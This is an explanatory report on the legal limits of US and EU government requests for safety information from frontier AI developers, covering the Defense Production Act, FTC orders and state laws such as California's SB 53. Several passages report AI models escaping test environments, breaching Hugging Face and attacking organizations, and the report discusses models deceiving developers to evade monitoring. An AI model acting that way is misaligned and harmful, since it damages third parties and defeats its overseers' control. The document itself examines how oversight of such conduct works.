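# Limits on government requests for information from AI developers about safety and future models

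## What governments ask AI developers, and what can limit them

Governments in the United States and the European Union ask the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models how they trained a model, what dangerous abilities their testers found, what has gone wrong, and what they plan to build next. An information request is any such demand or invitation to provide facts, documents, plans or estimates. An information mandate is a request that the law requires the developer to answer. Some requests rest on laws decades older than the technology and others on laws written for it, so the limits on them vary considerably.

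The hardest disputes are about future models. Officials who worry about sudden jumps in ability want to know what a developer's next model will be able to do. The developer can only forecast this, whereas it can look up how much computation its last model took. How far a government may require such forecasts is still unsettled.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are two of the best known. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Computers set these numbers from data during a training run, a continuous computation that can last for months. Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. One way is red-team testing, a structured attempt to find dangerous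 abilities or weaknesses, for instance by trying to get the model to write working malware.

Developers also use models internally, before or without releasing them to the public. This internal use matters to regulators because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the models had broken out of testing environments in both cases.

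### Why governments ask

Much of what an official would want to know about such an episode is in the developer's own logs. Before release, people outside the company normally cannot run the model. After release, they can query it, but they cannot see the training data, the test results the developer withheld, or any near misses.

Ten researchers at universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind made an early and influential case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024). They give three reasons to narrow the "information deficit" between industry and government. The first is awareness of risk. The abilities of frontier models are hard to predict, and the best-known public database of AI incidents, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, leaving out near misses and anticipated risks.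 The second is that a developer has less to gain by rushing the tests if it must show its safety results to somebody else. The third is that policymakers regulate badly when they know too little about the technology. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has since raised the same concern about hurry. In October 2026 she said competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on really testing their models, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026). This is her impression, not a measurement, but it is an understandable reason for wanting to read the test records.

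Kolt and colleagues also propose that only government receive details of how a developer builds and deploys its models, including upcoming training runs, because competitors could exploit them. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and only those other developers that also report. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the two categories is blurry, because a method for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

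They argue mostly by analogy that because aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators see new products early, an AI regulator should have similar access. The analogy seems sound on whether regulators should get information, but weaker on how they could use it. An aviation inspector can compare findings with detailed airworthiness standards, while an AI regulator has much less to compare a developer's answers about frontier models with.

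Kolt and colleagues raise several objections to their own scheme. A fundamental one is that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously. If many did so, they would no longer produce the information that officials wanted to collect. Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability arising from what it reports. But they also support reporting partly because scrutiny would make careless developers more careful, and a safe harbor removes some of the consequences of carelessness. They leave open how to balance these two aims.

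A reporting duty must also specify whom it covers. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so the threshold can apply to planned models as well as finished ones. However, it doesn't measure ability, and a company that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model while staying below it.

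### The forms a request takes

Requests differ in what sets them off, how often they recur and what happens to a developer that stays silent.

Under a standing reporting requirement, a company sends the government the same kind of information at set intervals. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes one such plan, a Commerce Department proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs. In a one-off survey or order, the government puts a single set of questions to selected companies, as the department's Bureau of Industry and Security did when it surveyed AI companies in January 2024.

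The European Commission's formal requests to developers are also one-off orders. The first went out in August 2026 and covered protecting models from theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring models after release. Companies must answer. If one does not, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

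A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony, often in an investigation of possible lawbreaking, and an agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's prior approval. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent civil investigative demands, a type of administrative subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with them cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency wanted marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. States can issue such subpoenas too. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that autumn,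 according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The time limit for an incident notice starts when an incident occurs. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026 that AI companies across the industry must give notice of incidents immediately and remedy them, as Curi also reported.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer agrees to share information but faces no legal penalty if it does not. In 2023, several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Bullock considers such promises weak because they let companies decide what to share and when.

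Voluntary answers can also lead to compulsory ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given documents about the summer's incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A developer that receives a polite inquiry from an authority with such powers presumably knows that a formal request may follow.

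### From present facts to forecasts

The form of a request determines how a developer must answer. The work and risk of answering depend more on what the government requests, which can be present facts, existing documents, plans or forecasts. Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells one model, keeps another for internal use, and plans to start training a third in the spring.

Suppose an official asks how many operations Larkfield used to train the model it sells. The answer is a present fact that an engineer can read from a log and an auditor could check, and the company reveals little beyond the figure.

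Next the official asks for existing documents, such as every record of red-team testing on the internal model. Larkfield writes nothing new, but staff must search through test logs and messages, and lawyers must read what they find before the company hands it over. The files will contain technical secrets, as well as candid remarks that people wrote for colleagues and would have phrased differently for a regulator.

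The government next asks which training runs above 10^26 operations Larkfield will start within six months. The company may not have decided. The chief executive has told investors that one such run will begin in the spring, but the head of research wants to wait for better chips, and the budget covers only half the cost. Any answer will describe Larkfield's plans only as of that week, and it is the kind of information a competitor would most like to have.

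Finally, the official asks Larkfield to forecast how likely the spring model is to be able to find unknown software flaws without human help. No file at Larkfield contains the answer, so staff have to choose a method, extrapolate from earlier models and estimate a probability. Two of the company's own scientists may give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and an honest estimate can still turn out wrong. If Larkfield says 5 percent and the model turns out to have this ability, a plaintiff may later quote the estimate in court. If Larkfield says 60 percent, officials may ask why it is going ahead.

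Forward-looking requests ask for plans or forecasts rather than present or past facts. They overlap somewhat with requests for documents. If someone at Larkfield has already written down a forecast, a subpoena for documents will cover it, and the company need only hand it over. A duty to produce a forecast that nobody has made is a heavier burden.

Kolt and colleagues included upcoming training runs and the uses a developer anticipates for a model in their 2024 list. For dangerous abilities, they wanted evidence of what a system has exhibited. They did not list predictions of what an untrained model will be able to do, so their proposal only partly supports a government that wants such predictions.

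### Three kinds of limit

Legal authority is the power to ask for the information. Bullock explains that a US agency can normally issue binding rules only if Congress has passed a law authorizing rules of that kind. By the same logic, a task force's announcement does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Even an authority with clear power over a company may not have clear power over the subject it is asking about. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while the developer is still testing them.

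The rights of the person or company asked can stop or narrow a request even when the government clearly has the authority to make it. A developer may object that a demand is too broad, or that the answer would expose a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the United States, it may also object that the request compels speech by legally forcing it to make a statement, which the First Amendment to the Constitution restricts. In the EU, a 2026 regulation available on EUR-Lex gives providers of general-purpose models procedural safeguards when the Commission considers fining them.

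A request can also fail for practical reasons, even if it is lawful and infringes nobody's rights. The developer may not know the answer, may lack the staff to compile it, or may give a wrong answer, by accident or on purpose. The government may be unable to keep the answer secure or to understand it. In June 2026 Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, which is a small number to read everything the largest developers could send.

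These limits affect one another. An agency will find it harder to defend a question as necessary if nobody can answer it reliably. That objection applies far more strongly to a request for Larkfield's forecast than to a request for the number in its training log.

### From October 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden's executive order directs the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models above the compute threshold.
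- January 2024: the department surveys selected AI companies.
- September 2024: it proposes a standing quarterly report.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- September 2025: California enacts a law that obliges large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents.
- August 2, 2026: the AI Office begins to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* had announced.
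- Late August 2026: the Commission uses its new power to demand information for the first time.
- October 2026: the FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies receive requests from the Commission about the summer's incidents.
- December 2026: the Commission assesses their replies and, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites, prepares formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

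## Finding legal authority for a request in the United States

An official needs authority from a statute to question Larkfield. A president cannot create that authority by executive order, which is an instruction to officials. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The justices held that his power to do so had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him.

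In 2023, the Biden administration wanted regular reports from frontier AI developers, but Congress had passed no law about such reports. Officials used the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 for the Korean War.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III provides for loans, purchase commitments and other financial help to expand production. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, which gives the president the power to obtain information.

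The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, part of the Defense Production Act, gives the president broad power to act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Act, so an official has to connect each demand with one of the Act's purposes.

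Congress added a procedural condition. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, the President must have rules requiring the appropriate officials to define the purpose of an inquiry in advance and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If another agency held Larkfield's red-team results, the official would have to explain why those results were inadequate.

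The fine for refusing a request for information under the Defense Production Act is at most $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 7688, a bill now in the House of Representatives, would raise the maximum to $100,000. Neither sum would worry a frontier developer, but a court order to comply with a subpoena would, because a company that defies such an order is in contempt of court.

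President Obama delegated the power to make these demands to the Commerce Department and other departments in a 2012 order, Executive Order 13603, and Commerce passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The order is still in use. President Trump amended it in 2026 so that the Interior and Energy departments could each use some of the Act's energy powers, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

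### The 2023 order, the survey and the proposed rule

In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act to require information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, what he called dual-use foundation models. These are roughly frontier models with potentially dangerous abilities. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, lists what companies had to report:

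- training and development activities, under way or planned, and how the company protects them from attack
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company protects those
- the results of red-team testing, with any measures the company took in response
- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks of national security concern

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

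The bureau first collected this information through a mandatory survey, which it issued on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Because Biden had asked for continuing reports, the bureau proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the survey recurring.

Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above the order's compute threshold or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. This brief notice would mainly have started a round of questions with short deadlines.

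Suppose Larkfield sends a notice on April 15 and the bureau's questions arrive on May 1. Larkfield has 30 days to answer, until May 31. On June 5 officials tell the company that its answers are incomplete. It then has 14 days, until June 19, to send a corrected version, and the 14-day cycle repeats as long as officials find gaps. On June 25 they ask for clarification of one answer, which gives Larkfield seven days, until July 2. The company can request more time for a clarification, but the proposal has no such provision for the 30-day and 14-day deadlines. The next quarterly notice is due on July 15.

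A company that stopped training large models would still have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

Under the bureau's rule, questions to developers had to cover the four subjects in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them. Bullock considered this one of the rule's most important features because it let officials change their questions as the technology changed. Developers would know when they had to answer, but could not predict every question.

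### Is the Act only for emergencies?

Critics attacked the order's legal basis as soon as Biden signed it, and several prominent Republican officials took up the criticism. Bullock cites as representative a comment on the proposed rule from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group. He says the foundation argued that the Act is an emergency statute, which the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes not directly related to defense production.

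The first claim is weak because Section 705 does not require the President to declare an emergency. H.R. 7688 would add that requirement, but only for the Title I power to put government contracts first. Adding it would hardly be necessary if the Act already contained it, although a House committee's view in 2026 is only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 1950.

President George H.W. Bush raised the concern behind this claim in 1992. As Bullock recounts, he objected that using section 705 to collect data on industry in peacetime would intrude into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses. Congress has since answered that objection by making clear that the section covers some peacetime work. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2017), it amended section 705 in 2003 to state that the power includes obtaining information for studies of the country's industrial base.

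Past practice supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys industries under section 705, and Bullock notes that it assessed the AI industry as early as 1994. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the bureau announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, as Newsroom America reported, though no emergency had prompted it.

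### Are AI safety reports about national defense?

The second claim is harder to dismiss. A court would have to start from the Act's definition of "national defense", and little of what that definition covers depends on making weapons. It includes programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure in 1994 and 2003.

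Presidents of both parties have read the definition broadly. Bullock cites the use of the Act to supply California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that President Trump formally determined in October 2026 that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes the statute for becoming a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy, but a government lawyer could cite the same history as evidence that the broad reading is now normal.

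Even under a broad definition, a question about AI is lawful only if the information helps the government administer the Act, which is mostly about what American industry can supply. The bureau gave four reasons for wanting the reports, and some fit that purpose better than others.

The bureau wanted to know how many companies were building advanced models so that the government could decide whether to stimulate development, which is an ordinary question for an industrial survey. It also wanted to know how developers tested their models for safety and reliability, because a model that behaves unpredictably is of little use in a missile launcher or a surveillance satellite. It asked about cybersecurity because the military could not rely on a model that an enemy might disable or manipulate. The reasons for asking about safety and cybersecurity are fairly sound, at least for models that defense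 companies might plausibly use.

The last reason was that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons. The bureau therefore wanted red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and it argued that these would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers. The subject falls within homeland security, so it satisfies the definition, but it is less closely connected than the other reasons to anything the Act lets a president do. An official who reads that a model can help design a pathogen will probably think first about restricting the model, and section 705 gives no power to do that.

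James Baker, a former federal judge who wrote about the Act and AI in 2021, expected "challenge and controversy" if the government used section 705 on AI companies. He still thought the section was clearly written and the authority was strong. Bullock agrees, and adds that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from running continuously. The text supports this reading, since it covers reports and record-keeping as well as studies. However, most past surveys were done once and ended in a written assessment of an industry, so a company challenging the rule could fairly call indefinite quarterly questioning new.

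### Two Supreme Court doctrines

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies' readings of old statutes easier to challenge. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Court abandoned this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before the bureau published its proposal. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's views.

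*Loper Bright* would hurt the government less here than the timing suggests. The justices also recognized that Congress sometimes leaves a decision to an agency's discretion, and they gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 uses that word and refers to the President's discretion. A judge would decide independently what "national defense" and "administration" of the Act mean. If the reports fell within those terms, the judge would probably give officials considerable room to choose which information was appropriate.

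The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a rarely invoked part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old provision and Congress had declined to enact a similar program itself.

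A challenger could make some of the same points about the AI rule. The statute dates from 1950, the industry is enormous, and the administration acted without waiting for Congress to legislate on AI. But the bureau claimed a modest power. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and it asked them for information but would not have required them to get permission to train or release anything. Congress has also expressly authorized information-gathering under the Act, whereas the EPA had to infer its power from a general phrase.

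The January 2024 survey therefore seems to have had a firm legal basis. The quarterly rule was probably lawful too, though its questions about misuse were more doubtful than the rest. If an agency used the reports to hold back a model until it was satisfied with the answers, it would be running a licensing system based on a power to ask questions. That system would be at serious risk under the major questions doctrine.

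No court has ruled on any of this. Bullock pointed out that probably only a developer subject to the rule could have sued, and the leading developers did not oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic's comments concerned timing, definitions and security. OpenAI asked the bureau to use the information solely to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. That restriction would have kept the rule close to the Act's focus on supply, where the rule's legal basis was strongest.

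### What survives of the order and the power

The quarterly rule ended for political reasons while it was still a proposal. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. Bullock had expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course.

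When Trump revoked the order, he withdrew an instruction to the Commerce Department but left in place section 705, which only Congress can repeal, and the 2012 delegation under which the department surveys other industries. The bureau could therefore send a new survey to frontier developers without a new law, and perhaps without a new executive order. A standing rule would take more work, because the 2024 proposal was designed to carry out the revoked order.

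All this assumes that the Act itself stays in force. Congress has always given it an expiry date, and has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. The recent renewals have been short:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Let the Act lapse, then revived it in November |
| January 30, 2026 | Extended it in the annual defense law, passed in December 2025 |
| September 30, 2026 | Extended it in a stopgap spending law |
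| December 11, 2026 | H.R. 7688 would extend it to September 30, 2031 |

Section 705 is in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11 unless Congress acts again. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the clause that set this date, and the President signed the law containing it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service noted in August that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

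The President's power to obtain information under section 705 might survive a lapse of the Act. The section is not one of the Act's few permanent provisions, but it allows the President to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On a natural reading, a subpoena sent the day after a lapse would still be valid.

A lapse limits what the government could usefully ask, because most of the Act is suspended and there is little left to administer. For example, federal agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority over other work, as the law firm Haynes Boone advised during the 2025 gap. The grace period is much more useful to an investigator checking whether a company obeyed the Act last year than to an official who wants to know about a model due next year.

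### The Federal Trade Commission's special reports

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, by contrast, has no expiry date. It lets the Commission order companies to file reports or "answers in writing to specific questions" about their organization, business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission can do this for a general study, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. If a company fails to file and ignores a notice of default for thirty days, it begins to incur a daily penalty.

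The Commission has already used this power on AI developers. In January 2024, the day before the Commerce Department issued its survey, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or confidant, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, made money from users' engagement, enforced age limits, and handled the personal information in conversations.

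These are detailed questions about safety testing, and a company must write answers to them as well as hand over existing files. In that respect section 6(b) gives an official about as much as section 705 does, but its purpose is different. Whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself is clearly a consumer protection agency's business, while whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen is much further from it. The Commission might tie the pathogen question to consumer protection through a company's public promises about safety, since a false promise can deceive customers, but it would then be asking more about whether the promise was true than about the danger.

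Neither statute gives the government a general power to inquire into AI safety, so an official choosing between them should start with the reason for the request. Section 705 suits questions about what the industry can supply for national defense, and section 6(b) suits questions about how companies treat their customers.

### What the Paperwork Reduction Act requires

An agency with statutory authority to demand information can still lose its power to penalize those who don't answer if it skips a procedural step. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency normally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, before asking ten or more people or companies identical questions, even if answering is voluntary. The agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then submits it to OMB and allows another 30 days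 for comments. If OMB approves, it issues a control number valid for up to three years.

The agency must display that number on the request. If it does not, the government cannot penalize anyone for failing to respond, even if another law would allow a penalty. A company can raise this defense at any point, including in court.

The threshold of ten helps explain the size of some inquiries. The Commission sent its 2020 orders on social media and video streaming to nine companies, its 2024 orders on AI partnerships to five, and its chatbot orders to seven. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency can question most of them individually without OMB's approval.

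The Commerce Department could not have used this route for its quarterly rule. OMB's regulations treat a reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as covering at least ten people, even if it affects fewer in practice. The bureau planned instead to rely on an approval it already held for its industrial surveys. According to the Federal Register, most of those surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research, and some include "a few non-standard questions".

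Questions about whether a model can replicate itself would have fit that description only loosely. An agency also needs new approval for any substantive change to an approved set of questions, which would have limited the bureau's ability to add topics. A developer facing a fine could have argued that the form's control number did not cover its questions. The bureau could have avoided this argument by seeking separate approval, but that would have taken several months.

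The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of particular companies. The civil investigative demands that the Federal Trade Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 therefore needed no control number, and neither company could use the lack of one as a reason to refuse to answer.

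## Deciding who must report, and what, about existing models

A legislature can avoid arguments over whether an old statute applies to AI safety by passing a new law that lists the companies, dangers and events it covers. However, companies then have no duty under that law to report anything outside the list. For example, California's definitions left out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### California's definitions

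Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, legislators dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. They also removed the attorney general's power to make rules, which had been in an earlier draft of SB 53. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature instead, so no official can widen the definitions without a new law.

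California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies can check both numbers in their own records, so they should rarely doubt whether the law applies to them.

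The definition of the danger is narrower than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
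- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. It would also exclude a chatbot that gave bad medical advice, however many people it harmed, because each case would be a separate incident and the model would have done nothing on the list.

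Companies must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second and third are unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

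Suppose Larkfield's internal model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, gets out of a test environment and copies patient records from a hospital. If nobody is hurt, Larkfield probably has nothing to report under SB 53, though data breach laws may apply. If the intrusion also disables equipment and a patient is injured, Larkfield must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

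### What companies publish and what they send

Under SB 53, developers publish much of the required information on their websites. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, stating, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

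Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to send that text to the state.

SB 53 requires large developers to send one regular report in confidence, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This requirement comes closest to addressing unreleased models, but it concerns models that a company is already using. Because developers only have to summarize their assessments, a company that tests its internal model thoroughly will have more to send than one that does the minimum its own framework requires.

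Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). That is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so bad publicity and the attorney general's attention are probably stronger reasons to comply.

### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the bill that preceded it, said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

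The wording of the law explains much of this. A break-in at a software company does not ordinarily injure anyone, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. The damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic harm. An official could have relied on the clause on deception, but would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

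Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered a different explanation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident unregulated. He also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his account of an OpenAI model is weak evidence. The distinction still matters to anyone amending the law, because deleting the few words that require an injury would bring such an incident under the law only if the model was not also below the threshold.

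### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

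The main differences are in timing and enforcement. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's act also creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential company reports. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already share.

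A 15-day limit gives a company time to find out what happened before it reports. Officials would get a warning while they might still be able to act if the limit were 72 hours, but the first report would contain more guesses. California's law lets a developer amend its report later, and the same provision would make a shorter deadline easier to meet.

Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus in these laws, and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. This agreement makes compliance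 easier for a company that operates nationwide, but it also means that a gap in California's definitions can easily turn up in other states' laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It borrows much of SB 53's wording, but its changes would give the government considerably more information.

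| | SB 53 (California law) | FRONTIER Act (House bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the previous 36 months |
| Catastrophic harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | Same |
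| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable in every case |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use risk | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, unless an official agrees to another schedule |
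| Redactions | Developer keeps the full text | Developer keeps it and sends a copy to the Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

Because the bill's penalty is daily, Larkfield could owe up to $30 million for filing an incident report 30 days late. Under SB 53 the limit would be $1 million, assuming that a court treated the late report as one violation.

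The bill would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether they had followed their own frameworks. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also need a government-licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. That organization would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and report to the government at least every six months.

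The bill would let an under secretary at the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. The same official could add questions to the incident form by regulation, whereas SB 53 limits the form to four items: the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Developers would therefore be less able to predict the questions, as under the quarterly rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but this time Congress would have expressly permitted the additions.

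Answers would also have more serious consequences, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer deciding how candidly to describe a worrying test result would know that its description might help justify a suspension.

### Where Congress stands

Merken and Scarcella explain that no general federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Existing disclosure duties apply to other kinds of damage. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

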